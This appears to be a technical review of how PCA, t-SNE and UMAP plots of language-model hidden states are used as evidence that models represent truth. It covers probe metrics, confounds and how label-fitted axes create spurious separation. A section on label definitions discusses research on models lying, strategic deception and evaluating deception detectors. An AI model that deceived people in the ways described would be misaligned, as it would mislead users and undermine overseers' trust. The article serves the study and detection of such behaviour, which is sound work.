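# PCA, t-SNE and UMAP plots as evidence that language models separate truth from lies

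## What the plots show and how they are made

A language model is a neural network that reads text as a string of tokens (words, pieces of words and punctuation marks) and predicts the next one. It processes the text through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers for every token, often about 4,000 of them, called the token's hidden state. To see whether a model distinguishes truth from falsehood, researchers feed it true and false statements, save one hidden state per statement and reduce each to two numbers, so that every statement can be plotted as a dot. They then colour the dots, for example blue for true and red for false. If the two colours gather in separate places, papers often present the plot as a sign that the model represents truth.

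The data are usually reduced to two dimensions with principal component analysis (PCA), which is more than a century old, or with one of two newer methods, t-SNE (2008) and UMAP (2018). All three were first used outside the study of language models. In their review of such methods, *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*, de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025) trace the earliest two-dimensional PCA plot they could find to a 1960 paper on the shells of 48 turtles, from a species whose females are larger than its males. A plot of true and false statements is the same kind of picture, but with thousands of measurements per statement instead of a few per turtle.

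### From a sentence to a coloured dot

A typical example is the t-SNE plot in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, 2026). The data came from TruthfulQA, a set of questions whose wrong answers mimic plausible human errors. For each question, Aiersilan paired the correct answer with one wrong answer picked at random, which gave 400 items, about half of them true. Aiersilan ran each item through Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers, and kept the hidden state of the answer's last token at layer 14. Aiersilan then ran t-SNE on these hidden states and coloured the truthful items blue and the others red. According to the caption, the two colours "form distinct clusters".

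A slightly simplified version can serve as a running example. It has 200 true statements, 200 false statements, and a model whose hidden states each have 4,096 numbers.

The first step is to write true and false statements. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) used the template "The city of [city] is in [country]" to make one true and one false statement per city, so 200 cities would yield 400 statements. They chose the countries for the false statements at random, in proportion to how often each country appeared in the true ones. Otherwise, if a country such as China appeared in many true statements and few false ones, the word "China" alone would be evidence that a statement was true.

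The researcher next chooses one hidden state to save for each statement. A ten-token statement produces 320 of them in a model with 32 layers. Marks and Tegmark chose by swapping hidden states between a prompt with a true statement and a prompt with a false one, and checking which swaps changed the model's true-or-false answer. For LLaMA-2-13B, this led them to layer 15 and the full stop at the end of the statement. Plots made from the last word instead sometimes grouped statements by that word, so that those ending in "China" sat together whether they were true or false. Other papers choose differently. For example, *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) takes the last token before the model begins its reply.

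The running example is now a table with 400 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 1.6 million numbers. The map will reduce these to 800 numbers, two coordinates for each row.

### How PCA draws the map

Write $x_1, \dots, x_{400}$ for the hidden states. PCA first centres them: it computes their average $\mu$ and subtracts it from each. It then forms the covariance matrix

$$C = \frac{1}{399}\sum_{i=1}^{400}(x_i-\mu)(x_i-\mu)^{\top},$$

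a square table with 4,096 rows and columns. The entry in row $j$ and column $k$ measures how far the $j$-th and $k$-th numbers of the hidden states rise and fall together, and the diagonal holds the variance of each number on its own. For any direction $v$ of length 1 in the full space (the original space of 4,096 dimensions), the variance of the data along that direction equals $v^{\top}Cv$. The first principal component, PC1, is the direction that makes this quantity largest. PC2 is the direction that makes it largest among those at right angles to PC1. In the language of linear algebra, they are the two eigenvectors of $C$ with the largest eigenvalues, and the eigenvalues are the variances. Statement $i$ lands on the map at $v_1\cdot(x_i-\mu)$ across and $v_2\cdot(x_i-\mu)$ up.

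PC1 therefore reflects whatever spreads the data most. Suppose hidden states had only two numbers, one running evenly from −10 to 10 with the length of the statement and the other equal to 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones. If the two are unrelated, the variance is about 33 along the first number and 1 along the second. PC1 would be length, and a plot of PC1 alone would not separate true statements from false ones, even though the second number separates them perfectly.

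The first two components can also hold only a small share of the total variance. De Bodt and colleagues made a PCA map of 485,900 paragraphs from the Simple English Wikipedia, each of which a language model had turned into a list of 768 numbers. The first two components held 6.6 percent of the total variance. For a set of mouse brain cells, after some preliminary reduction, they held 49.1 percent.

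t-SNE and UMAP give up on straight axes. Both start from each point's nearest neighbours in the full space and arrange the dots so that neighbours stay close while points that are not neighbours end up apart. One can picture springs between neighbours and a mild repulsion among all the dots. UMAP's springs pull harder, which makes its clusters tighter. In t-SNE a setting called perplexity fixes roughly how many neighbours count for each point (Aiersilan used 30). The price, as de Bodt and colleagues warn, is that the distance between two clusters on the map does not indicate how far apart they lie in the full space.

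In their normal form, all three methods ignore the labels. The formula for $C$ doesn't use them, so PCA would put the 400 dots in the same positions without the label column; the colours are added afterwards. Much of the appeal of such figures is that the method separated the classes without the labels. (Supervised methods such as linear discriminant analysis use the labels to search for the view that best separates the classes.) But labels can still affect a plot indirectly. Aiersilan picked layer 14 for the t-SNE plot because a classifier trained on the labels did best there.

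### Measuring the separation

Papers usually print a number or two beside the picture, and the numbers measure different things.

A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a label from hidden states. A linear probe multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight learned in training and adds up the results. For example, if hidden states have two numbers and the weights are 2 and −1, the state (3, 1) scores 5 and the state (1, 4) scores −2. If positive means true, the probe classifies the first statement as true and the second as false. With 4,096 weights and a few hundred statements, a linear probe can generally fit any labels, even random ones, so only its performance on held-out data is informative. Held-out data is data that wasn't used to choose the direction, the layer or the settings. Aiersilan trained on 70 percent of the items, used 10 percent for validation and tested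 on the remaining 20 percent, or 80 items.

The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen true item scores above a randomly chosen false one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose three true statements score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three false ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The true statement scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs (the exception is 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89. Aiersilan's best linear probe on the TruthfulQA items reached 0.914 with Llama, at layer 13, and a small neural network reached the same value at layer 14. The best layer was chosen by this same test score, so 0.914 is probably a little too high.

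Cohen's d is the difference between two group means divided by the standard deviation within the groups. If the true statements score 4, 6 and 8 and the false ones score 1, 3 and 5, the means are 6 and 3, the standard deviation in each group is 2, and d is 1.5. Cohen's d suits a single direction, such as one principal component. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), which studies the language of a text rather than its truth, computes 150 principal components and keeps the one with the largest d between two languages. PCA does not use labels, but this selection does, so a plot along the chosen component would look separated partly because the component was chosen for its separation.

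The silhouette score measures whether points are closer to their own group than to another. For each point, let $a$ be its average distance to the rest of its own group and $b$ its average distance to the nearest other group. The point's score is $(b-a)/\max(a,b)$, and the score for a whole dataset is the average over its points. A point with $a=2$ and $b=5$ scores 0.6. A point with $a=5$ and $b=4$ scores −0.2 because it is closer to another group than to its own.

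These measures can give very different results on the same data. Suppose each of the 4,096 numbers in a hidden state varies independently with a standard deviation of 1, and truth shifts just one of them by 4. Along that number, d is 4 and the AUROC is 0.998. But the silhouette score in the full space is only about 0.001, because variation in the other numbers makes the typical distance between two statements almost the same within a group (about 90.5) as across groups (about 90.6). Computed from the one number that tracks truth, the silhouette score is about 0.7. Real hidden states are less tidy, but a silhouette score always needs a note on whether it describes the map or the full space.

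### What the colours stand for

Papers in this area colour their dots by at least three different distinctions between "true" and "false". The sentence "The capital of Australia is Sydney" can illustrate all of them.

The simplest label is that the statement is false. A researcher writes the statement and the model reads it, without being asked whether it is true. Marks and Tegmark study only this case and explicitly exclude correct question answering, deception and compliance. Their example of compliance is a prompt that asks for an incorrect answer about where Paris is, followed by "Paris is in Egypt". A model that produced this false sentence would only be following the instruction.

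A different label marks whether the model's own answer is wrong. The model gets the question and generates "Sydney", and the researcher checks this against an answer key. *LLM Microscope* (2025) defines the label this way. The label does not record why the model was wrong. It may never have learned the fact, or it may have learned it and still answered incorrectly.

A model may also say something that it has the means to know is false. For example, it may name Canberra when asked plainly for Australia's capital, but Sydney under another prompt. Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) tested for this in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*. They sampled six answers to each question under a neutral prompt and counted the model as knowing the answer only if all six were correct. When they altered the prompt, the models got between 4 and 24 percent of those questions wrong.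 Some errors appeared even under a prompt that asked for entirely factual answers, so a known falsehood need not be a lie in the everyday sense.

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, distinguish lies from inaccuracies. A lie is a statement that differs from what the model believes, made so that the listener will accept it. An inaccuracy is a belief that differs from the facts. They use "belief" in a practical sense, for the answer that the model gives consistently when nothing in the prompt pushes it to deceive. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, point out that a model trained to claim the sky is green lies only if it still believes otherwise. Such beliefs are hard to determine. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, show that a prompt meant to make a model lie can apparently change what it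 believes instead, so that its false statement is an honest mistake. They also treat strategic deception, the attempt to plant a false belief in order to achieve something, as a narrower category than saying known falsehoods.

Aiersilan's figure labels its red dots "hallucinated", a word that usually describes a model's own errors. But the benchmark supplied every answer and Llama only read them, so the colours show which text is false, not whether Llama would have made those mistakes. In some other papers, the colours are even less directly related to whether a statement is true. In *When Thinking LLMs Lie* (2025), red and blue distinguish a liar prompt template from a baseline template. In *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025), red marks a response that is inconsistent with the model's answer to a follow-up question.

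### Four claims in one picture

Suppose the labels are clear and the running example produces a plot with blue points on the left and red points on the right. Readers tend to draw four conclusions from it at once.

The most modest claim is separability, which means that the labels can be predicted from the hidden states. Even without a plot, a probe with a good AUROC on held-out data establishes this.

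A stronger claim is that the data form two distinct groups, which someone could find without the labels. Aiersilan makes this claim in an appendix, citing a t-SNE map for another model, Qwen2.5-7B, as confirmation of "a genuine geometric separation in hidden-state space". But data can be separable without forming two groups. If the scores of the true and false items each followed a bell curve of the same width, an AUROC of 0.914 would correspond to a Cohen's d of about 1.9, and two equally large bell curves merge into a single hump unless d exceeds 2. A score like Aiersilan's is therefore compatible with one continuous cloud along the probe's direction, bluer at one end and redder at the other. Data can also form groups that have little to do with truth. In the online interactive charts for Marks and Tegmark's *The Geometry of Truth*, a dataset of claims about companies spreads out mainly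 by which of three sentence templates each claim uses, and hardly by whether the claim is true.

The next claim is that the two groups of statements differ in truth and not in something else. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) draw a toy version of the usual plot, with blue and red dots well apart, and ask whether the gap captures truth or "some other property". In the city statements, that property could be word association. "Beijing" and "China" are closely associated, while "Baghdad" and "China" are not, so a model that represented only the strength of association would produce much the same two clouds as a model that represented truth, and the plot cannot distinguish the two. A property like this, which differs between the true and false statements along with truth, is called a confound.

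The strongest claim is that the model uses the difference when it produces text. Herrmann and Levinstein list use as one of four requirements for calling a representation belief-like, along with accuracy, coherence and uniformity. A hidden state can contain information that has little effect on the model's output. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024), a probe chose among 30 answers that a model had generated to the same question, and its choices were more accurate than the model's ordinary answers. The hidden states carried information about which answer was right, but the model could still give a wrong one. A plot shows only the hidden states at one layer, so even a perfect plot can't show whether later layers use the difference.

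### What the plots are good for

The plots are still useful, and the best defence of them comes from people who know their faults. A review by de Bodt and 20 co-authors, including Leland McInnes, who helped to create UMAP, treats such maps as part of exploratory data analysis, the statistician John Tukey's name for looking at data before one has a hypothesis to test. Tukey called the eye "the best finder we have of the wholly unanticipated". In their own work, the reviewers found clusters of retracted papers in a map of paper abstracts, and used other maps to find mislabelled and duplicated samples. Maps also help readers check a paper's account of its data, since few people download the dataset but anyone can look at a map and notice that something is wrong.

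Marks and Tegmark's plot of a dataset that joins two statements about cities with "and" showed a small, unplanned cluster that a table of probe accuracies would not have revealed. Reading the statements in the cluster suggested that they were grouped together because both halves of each statement named the same country. This was a better explanation than the presence of China or India, which many of the statements mentioned.

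The review also advises researchers to run clustering and classification on higher-dimensional data rather than on the two-dimensional map, and to test independently whatever the map suggests, because visual impressions form immediately and wrong ones are hard to shake off. It says a map should not be used to support definitive scientific statements about the data. *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026) largely follows this advice. It uses its two principal components only for display and computes no clustering statistic from them. At one layer, it also measures how closely PC1 tracks the length of the hidden-state vectors, and repeats the PCA after scaling every vector to the same length.

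## What the mathematics says about PCA and other linear projections

PCA keeps the directions along which the hidden states vary most. Whether truth is one of them depends on how far apart the hidden states of true and false statements are, how many of each the dataset contains, and what else varies in it.

### How PCA can hide a real difference

Consider a truth direction, a direction in the full space along which true and false statements differ. Let $s^2$ be the variance along it within each group, $D$ the gap between the two group means, and $p$ the share of statements that are true. The total variance along the direction is then

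$$s^2 + p(1-p)D^2.$$

The second term comes from the gap between the two groups' means. If the false statements average 0 and the true ones average $D$, the whole dataset averages $pD$. The true group's mean is $(1-p)D$ above that, and the false group's mean is $pD$ below it. Squaring these distances and weighting each by its group's share gives $p(1-p)^2D^2 + (1-p)p^2D^2$, which simplifies to $p(1-p)D^2$. Yata and Aoshima (2015), in *Principal component analysis based clustering for high-dimension, low-sample-size data*, give the same result for all directions at once. The covariance matrix of a two-group dataset is the weighted average of the groups' own covariance matrices, plus $p(1-p)$ times a matrix built from the difference between their means.

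Suppose $s^2 = 1$ and $D = 4$, so Cohen's d is 4 and the two groups barely overlap. Suppose also that the statements vary by topic along two other directions, unrelated to truth and to each other, with variances of 4 and 3, and that they vary less in every remaining direction. The rank of truth then depends on the share of true statements:

| Share of true statements | Variance along the truth direction | Rank |
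|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.00 | PC1 |
| 30% | 4.36 | PC1 |
| 20% | 3.56 | PC2 |
| 10% | 2.44 | PC3 |

When half the statements are true, the map shows two clear groups. When one in ten is true, it shows only the two topic directions and the colours are mixed throughout, even though Cohen's d is still 4. Researchers who write their own statements usually balance true and false ones, but in a dataset of a model's own answers the balance depends on the model's accuracy. A model that answers 90 percent of the questions correctly gives the same variance as in the last row, because $p(1-p)$ is the same for 0.9 and 0.1.

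The formula also explains why truth is so often PC1 when every statement comes from one template, as in the curated datasets of Marks and Tegmark. A weaker truth signal, with $D = 2$ and half the statements true, has a variance of 2, so it ranks third behind the two topics, whose variances are 4 and 3. If the dataset instead used a single template and a single topic, the topic variances might fall to 0.5 and 0.4, and truth would become PC1 with the same variance of 2. When truth is PC1, it therefore has more variance than any other direction in that dataset. With more varied text, the same model could produce a plot with no visible split between true and false statements.

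The direction that separates the groups can even be among those with the least variance. Scrucca (2015), in *Dimension reduction for model-based clustering*, describes a 1983 example by Chang with 15 dimensions and a fifth of the points in one group. Along the best direction, the two groups lie almost ten within-group standard deviations apart. But $s^2$ is only about 0.02 there and $D$ about 1.4, so the formula gives a total variance of about 0.33, compared with roughly 1 in most other directions. When Scrucca simulated 300 points from this example, a plot of PC1 and PC2 showed no groups. Seeing the groups required plotting PC1 with PC15, the last component.

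### When there are fewer statements than dimensions

The figures so far assume that the exact variances are known. In the running example, PCA has to estimate a 4,096 × 4,096 covariance matrix from only 400 statements, so the estimated PC1 can point well away from the true one.

*High-Dimensional Data Analysis for Elliptically Symmetric Distributions* (2026) reviews the standard result for the simplest case, in which one direction has variance $\lambda$ and all the others have variance 1. Let $\gamma$ be the number of dimensions divided by the number of data points. For large datasets, the squared cosine of the angle between the estimated PC1 and the true one approaches

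$$\frac{1-\gamma/(\lambda-1)^2}{1+\gamma/(\lambda-1)}$$

if $\lambda$ is greater than $1+\sqrt{\gamma}$. Below that threshold it approaches zero, and PC1 is no better than a random direction.

For 400 statements with 4,096 numbers each, $\gamma$ is 10.24 and the threshold is 4.2. The truth direction's variance of 5 is just above it. The squared cosine between the estimated PC1 and the truth direction is 0.10, so the cosine is 0.32 and the gap along the estimated PC1 is about 0.32 × 4, or 1.3 standard deviations instead of 4, which is too small to produce two separate humps. The topic directions, with variances of 4 and 3, fall below the threshold, as does the truth direction when only a tenth of the statements are true. The result applies to bell-shaped data, so these numbers are a rough guide for data with two groups.

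Real hidden states are usually easier for PCA, because much of their variance lies in far fewer than 4,096 directions. PCA can also work well in high dimensions if the gap is large enough. Yata and Aoshima prove that PC1 separates two groups, even with only a few points, if $D^4$ far exceeds the sum of the squared variances within each group (and some milder conditions hold). In one of their simulations, the group means differed by 1 in every dimension, so the gap grew as they added dimensions. With 5,000 dimensions, PC1 separated the groups with only three points. In the running example, $D^4$ is 256 and the sum of squared variances is about 4,096, so the condition fails.

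A clear split on a PCA plot is good evidence of a large gap in the full space, whatever property the gap reflects, but a plot without a split is only weak evidence that there is no gap.

### How labels can create separation from noise

PCA does not use the labels, which is one protection against finding a split that isn't there. If someone coloured the 400 dots at random, 200 of each colour, the gap between the colours along any one component would typically be about 0.1 standard deviations. Choosing the most separated of 150 components, as *Steering the Language Axis* did with its two languages, would raise that to about 0.3. But many plots use an axis fitted to the labels, which can produce far more separation even when the labels are random.

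The simplest such axis runs from the mean of the false statements to the mean of the true ones. Suppose the hidden states are pure noise, with $m$ independent numbers of variance 1, and that half of the $n$ statements carry the label "true" at random. Each group mean averages $n/2$ statements, so each of its numbers has variance $2/n$. The difference between the two means has variance $4/n$ in each of the $m$ dimensions. Its expected squared length is $4m/n$, and its length is close to

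$$2\sqrt{m/n}.$$

This length is also the gap between the groups after projecting the dots onto the axis. The projected dots within each group still have a standard deviation of about 1, so the formula gives the gap in standard deviations. With $m$ = 4,096 and $n$ = 400, the gap is 6.4 standard deviations. The blue and red dots would form two compact clusters with a wide empty space between them, even though the labels mean nothing.

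New dots would not separate at all, because only the original dots helped to set the axis. A hidden state of 4,096 numbers, each with variance 1, has a squared length of about 4,096, and 1/200 of it goes into its group's mean. This shifts its own projection onto the axis by about (4,096/200)/6.4, or 3.2, towards its group's side. True statements shift 3.2 one way and false statements 3.2 the other, which puts the group means about 6.4 apart. A new statement has no such shift, so its expected position does not depend on its label.

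Real hidden states are correlated, which makes the problem smaller. Write $\Sigma$ for the covariance matrix within each group and $\mathrm{tr}$ for the sum of a matrix's diagonal. The squared length of the difference between the means is now about $4\,\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma/n$. The axis also tends to lie along directions of high variance, so the variance of the projected dots is about $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma^2)/\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma$ instead of 1. Dividing the gap by the new standard deviation gives the same formula as before, with $m$ replaced by the effective dimension

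$$m_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{(\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma)^2}{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma^2)}.$$

If the data vary equally in 50 directions and not at all in the rest, the effective dimension is 50. If one direction has variance 10 and ninety others have variance 1, the effective dimension is $100^2/190$, or about 53, because the large direction contributes more than half of the denominator. An effective dimension of 100 would reduce the spurious separation in the running example from 6.4 to 1.0. That would still give an AUROC of about 0.76 on the dots used to set the axis, where the correct value is 0.5.

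*Direction-Projection-Permutation for High Dimensional Hypothesis Tests* (Wei, Lee and colleagues, 2013) shows the effect with a slightly more elaborate classifier. The researchers drew two groups of 50 points from the same 1,000-dimensional bell curve and projected them onto the classifier's axis, where the groups looked very well separated. When the researchers shuffled the labels and refitted the axis, the shuffled groups looked just as well separated. Permutation tests, which a later section covers, use this comparison between real and shuffled labels.

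Ruiz-Perez, Guan and colleagues (2020), in *So you think you can PLS-DA?*, tested PLS-DA on random points with random labels at four ratios of points to dimensions, from two points per dimension to 200 dimensions per point. PLS-DA is a relative of PCA that finds directions in which the data vary together with the labels. With two groups, its first component is exactly the difference between the means. The formula predicts separations of 1.4, 2.8, 8.9 and 28 standard deviations for the four ratios. The plotted groups moved apart as the dimensions increased, but the error rate stayed between 0.48 and 0.53 in cross-validation, where each point is classified using an axis fitted without it.

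The same thing happens when the labels do carry some information. In *Can We Trust Score Plots?*, Bevilacqua and Bro (2020) simulated data with 360 variables, only ten of which differed between the groups. They fitted PLS-DA to 40 samples and kept 1,960 for testing. The 40 samples appeared perfectly separated on the plot, but the test samples overlapped heavily. They found a similar contrast in blood samples from women who were healthy at the time, half of whom later developed cancer. A plot made with a variant of PLS-DA showed the 240 samples used for fitting split almost perfectly, but the split disappeared in the other samples. In both cases, cross-validated plots resembled the test plots. Bevilacqua and Bro recommend that journals reject plots of the fitted samples unless the model predicts new samples about as well.

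Researchers who compare the shapes of bones and faces have also met this problem. They sometimes run PCA on the group means instead of the individuals, which makes the axes depend on the labels. *Thirty years of geometric morphometrics* gives an example with three groups, made up of 100 males and two random halves of a set of 100 females. The two female groups overlapped completely under ordinary PCA but moved slightly apart under the label-based version. They moved apart less when ordinary PCA first reduced the data to four components, as one would expect from a lower effective dimension. *An Exploration of Pathologies of Multilevel Principal Components Analysis* reports that spurious differences of this kind shrank considerably as the number of samples per group rose.

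Label-guided axes can still separate new statements better than PCA does. In the balanced example with a real gap of 4, independent noise in 4,096 dimensions and 400 statements, the noise lengthens the difference between the means to $\sqrt{16 + 40.96}$, or about 7.5. The fitted dots therefore separate by 7.5 standard deviations. New dots separate by 16/7.5, or about 2.1, compared with 1.3 for PCA. Held-out dots are needed to measure how well the direction works, because the fitted dots exaggerate the separation.

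### A truth signal with under 3 percent of the variance

Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, measured how much of the difference between true and false text in the hidden states of real language models lies along the axis between the two group means. Detectors for hallucinations (false or unsupported statements) had become increasingly complex, and they wanted to know whether detecting hallucinations from hidden states required such complex methods.

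They used three open models, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. The data were 4,135 items from TruthfulQA and two sets of dialogue replies, 20,000 from HaluEval and 5,848 from FaithDial. The models did not write the answers. They read factual and hallucinated ones that the datasets supplied, and the researchers recorded the hidden state of the last token. Three models and three datasets give nine combinations, and for each one Lee and colleagues used the layer where a linear probe did best. They split the data into five parts, fitted the axis and the classifiers on four of them and tested on the fifth, in rotation. The resulting AUROCs, averaged over the nine combinations, were:

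| What the classifier could use | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The mean-difference axis alone | 0.834 |
| That axis and four further directions | 0.891 |
| All dimensions, ordinary logistic regression | 0.928 |
| All dimensions, logistic regression with a penalty on large weights | 0.952 |
| All dimensions after removing the mean-difference axis | 0.499 |

Cohen's d along the axis was between 1.2 and 1.6 according to the main text, and between 1.16 and 1.69 in the appendix's detailed results. Yet the axis accounted for less than 3 percent of the total variance. By the variance formula, a Cohen's d of 1.5 between two equal groups accounts for a little over a third of the variance along the axis, so the gap between true and false contributed only about 1 percent of the variance in the hidden states.

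A share this small does not by itself keep truth from showing on a PCA map, because the first two components may also hold little of the variance. They held only 6.6 percent in the Wikipedia data that de Bodt and colleagues mapped. A better test is to reduce the hidden states with and without the labels and compare how much of the truth signal each version retains. When Lee and colleagues did this on TruthfulQA, five components chosen for their variance gave an average AUROC of 0.795, while five chosen by PLS-DA, which uses the labels, gave 0.926. With 100 variance-based components, the AUROC rose to 0.925. Much of the truth signal therefore lay beyond the first five variance-based components, and a PCA map shows only two.

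Lee and colleagues use the labels in their own two-dimensional figure, which shows TruthfulQA items at layer 18 of Qwen2.5-7B. The two groups are clearly separated along the mean-difference axis and overlap in the perpendicular direction. Part of that contrast is automatic, because the groups have the same average in every direction perpendicular to that axis. It is also unclear from the caption whether the points are held out, and the paper describes cross-validation only for the AUROCs. If the plotted points were also used to compute the axis, the noise formula implies that noise alone could separate the groups by up to 1.9 standard deviations if the dimensions are independent, but by only 0.3 if the effective dimension is 100.

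The reported separation may be somewhat inflated. If the groups were normally distributed, the held-out AUROCs on TruthfulQA would imply a Cohen's d of about 1.3, but the reported values average 1.65. On HaluEval, which has almost five times as many items, the two values nearly agree (1.57 and 1.59). This pattern is consistent with computing d on the same points used to set the axis, but the mismatch could also arise because the groups were not exactly normal. The held-out AUROC for the model and dataset in the figure was 0.815, so there is a real separation even if the figure exaggerates it.

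### Why removing the axis leaves only chance

The mathematics guarantees a result very close to the table's fall to 0.499, which Lee and colleagues cite as evidence both that the axis is necessary for detection and that the signal is genuine. *LEACE* (2023), which introduces a method for removing a concept from hidden states, proves that if two groups have exactly the same mean, no linear classifier can predict the label with a lower expected loss than a constant guess, for any of the usual (convex) loss functions. The reverse also holds. As He, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, this means that after such a removal, a fully fitted logistic probe gives every item the same score, so its AUROC on the data used for the removal is exactly 0.5.

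Lee and colleagues used the training items to remove the axis, which left the probe nothing to learn from those items. The probe would have scored near 0.5 on the held-out items whether the labels stood for truth, length or the first letter of the sentence, so the result cannot show that the axis represents truth.

The other directions are still useful, as the rise from 0.834 to 0.952 shows. Suppose one number in the hidden state is $a = t + e$, where $t$ is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones and $e$ is noise, and another is $b = e$, the same noise. The number $b$ has the same average in both groups, so it cannot separate them by itself. Yet $a - b$ equals $t$ and separates the groups perfectly. A classifier that uses all the dimensions can cancel noise in this way, but a plot along the mean-difference axis cannot. When Lee and colleagues used a form of linear discriminant analysis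 that corrects for correlated noise, the AUROC reached 0.920, which closed about 73 percent of the gap between the single axis and the best classifier.

Information about the label can also survive the removal. He and colleagues, working with chest X-rays, tried to remove any sign that a patient had a chest tube, which was strongly associated with the diagnosis. Afterward, a probe could still detect the tubes among patients with the same diagnosis. By analogy, a probe that scores 0.5 on a mixed set of statements could still separate true from false within a single topic.

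### What Lee and colleagues checked

Lee and colleagues mainly checked whether answer length could be a confound. Word count gave AUROCs of 0.546 on TruthfulQA, 0.610 on HaluEval and 0.511 on FaithDial, far below the probes, and correcting for length changed the probes' AUROC by at most 0.003. Perplexity, which measures how unexpected a text is to the model, did slightly worse than length, averaging 0.533. The axis is therefore unlikely to simply track answer length or predictability. But they report no wording-only baseline, a classifier that uses the words and nothing from inside the model. If the writers of the false answers favoured certain words or phrases, the axis could reflect that instead.

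They also tried moving Qwen's hidden states along the axis while the model was running. Across the range they tested, this changed its score on multiple-choice TruthfulQA questions by 0.058, while moving them along ten random directions produced no consistent trend. They describe this as a pilot with one model and one dataset.

Lee and colleagues limit their conclusions to answers that the model reads, but they also tested answers that it writes. On 817 TruthfulQA examples with the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B, the AUROC was 0.943 for supplied answers. When they applied the mean-difference axis from those answers to the model's own answers, the AUROC was 0.477, slightly worse than guessing. The axes for the two kinds of answer were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine of −0.095.

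The axes also differed between datasets. Axes fitted to two halves of TruthfulQA with different question categories had an average cosine of 0.85, while axes fitted to different datasets had an average of 0.12. Lee and colleagues think the difference between datasets reflects different types of hallucination, since the axis carried over well between subjects within one benchmark. But the two halves of TruthfulQA also have the same authors, format and style, and they accept that differences in how the datasets were made may play a part.

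## What the mathematics says about t-SNE and UMAP

Unlike PCA, t-SNE and UMAP work only from the distances between statements. Both turn these distances into neighbour weights and then arrange the dots to match the weights, so the map loses whatever the weights leave out.

### How t-SNE draws the map

The method comes from van der Maaten and Hinton (2008), in *Visualizing Data using t-SNE*. For each statement $i$, it gives every other statement $j$ a probability of being $i$'s neighbour:

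$$p_{j|i}=\frac{\exp(-\|x_i-x_j\|^2/2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(-\|x_i-x_k\|^2/2\sigma_i^2)}.$$

The probability falls with distance, at a rate set by the width $\sigma_i$. Each statement has its own width, generally smaller where the data are denser. The user chooses a perplexity, typically between 5 and 50, and the algorithm searches for the $\sigma_i$ that produces it at each statement. The perplexity of a list of probabilities is $2^H$, where $H=-\sum_j p_{j|i}\log_2 p_{j|i}$ is the entropy in bits. A statement with 30 equally likely neighbours has a perplexity of 30. One with three neighbours at probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 has an entropy of 1.5 bits and a perplexity of about 2.8, slightly less than three because the probabilities are unequal.

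t-SNE then makes the probabilities symmetric. With $n$ statements, the weight of a pair is $p_{ij}=(p_{j|i}+p_{i|j})/2n$, and the weights of all ordered pairs add up to 1.

The dots on the map, $y_1,\dots,y_n$, have similarities of their own:

$$q_{ij}=\frac{(1+\|y_i-y_j\|^2)^{-1}}{\sum_{k\neq l}(1+\|y_k-y_l\|^2)^{-1}}.$$

This curve falls much more slowly than the bell curve in the first formula. The difference is deliberate, because a plane has too little room for points that lie at moderate distances from one another in many dimensions. In ten dimensions, 11 points can all be equally far apart, but in a plane only three can. An older version of the method used a bell curve, $\exp(-d^2)$, on the map too, and many small attractions crushed the dots together in the middle. Before the division by the total, similarity falls to half its maximum at a map distance of 0.8 under the bell curve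 and 1 under t-SNE's curve. It falls to a hundredth of its maximum at 2.1 and 9.9 respectively. Switching to t-SNE's curve therefore leaves close neighbours about where they were but moves moderately dissimilar points much further apart, which opens up the white space between groups.

Finally, t-SNE moves the dots to reduce the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly the map's similarities match the weights:

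$$\sum_{i\neq j}p_{ij}\log\frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}}.$$

The sum becomes large when two likely neighbours end up far apart. Placing two unrelated points close together adds much less to it. The algorithm starts from a small random cloud or another initial layout and shifts each dot a little at a time, towards dots that are too far away for their weight and away from dots that are too close. Van der Maaten and Hinton also multiplied every $p_{ij}$ by 4 in the first 50 of their 1,000 steps. This "early exaggeration" pulls natural clusters into tight clumps that can still move past one another.

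### Adding a constant to every squared distance

Suppose the 400 statements of the running example form two groups of 200. The squared distance is 2 between any two statements in the same group and 10 between any two in different groups. The silhouette score in the full space is then $1-\sqrt{2/10}$, or 0.55. Adding 1,000 to every squared distance lowers the score to $1-\sqrt{1002/1010}$, or 0.004, which indicates almost no separation between the groups. t-SNE still produces the same map.

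In the first formula, adding a constant $C$ to each squared distance multiplies every exponential by $\exp(-C/2\sigma_i^2)$. This factor appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels. The probabilities for any given width are therefore unchanged, and the search for the width that gives the chosen perplexity ends at the same value. Only differences between squared distances matter, and the difference here is 8 in both datasets. Since the probabilities are identical, two runs that start from the same layout take identical steps.

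One way to build a dataset with the larger distances is to give each statement its own extra dimension, in which it has the value $\sqrt{500}$ and all the other statements have 0. Any two statements then differ in two of the new dimensions, which adds 500 + 500 = 1000 to their squared distance.

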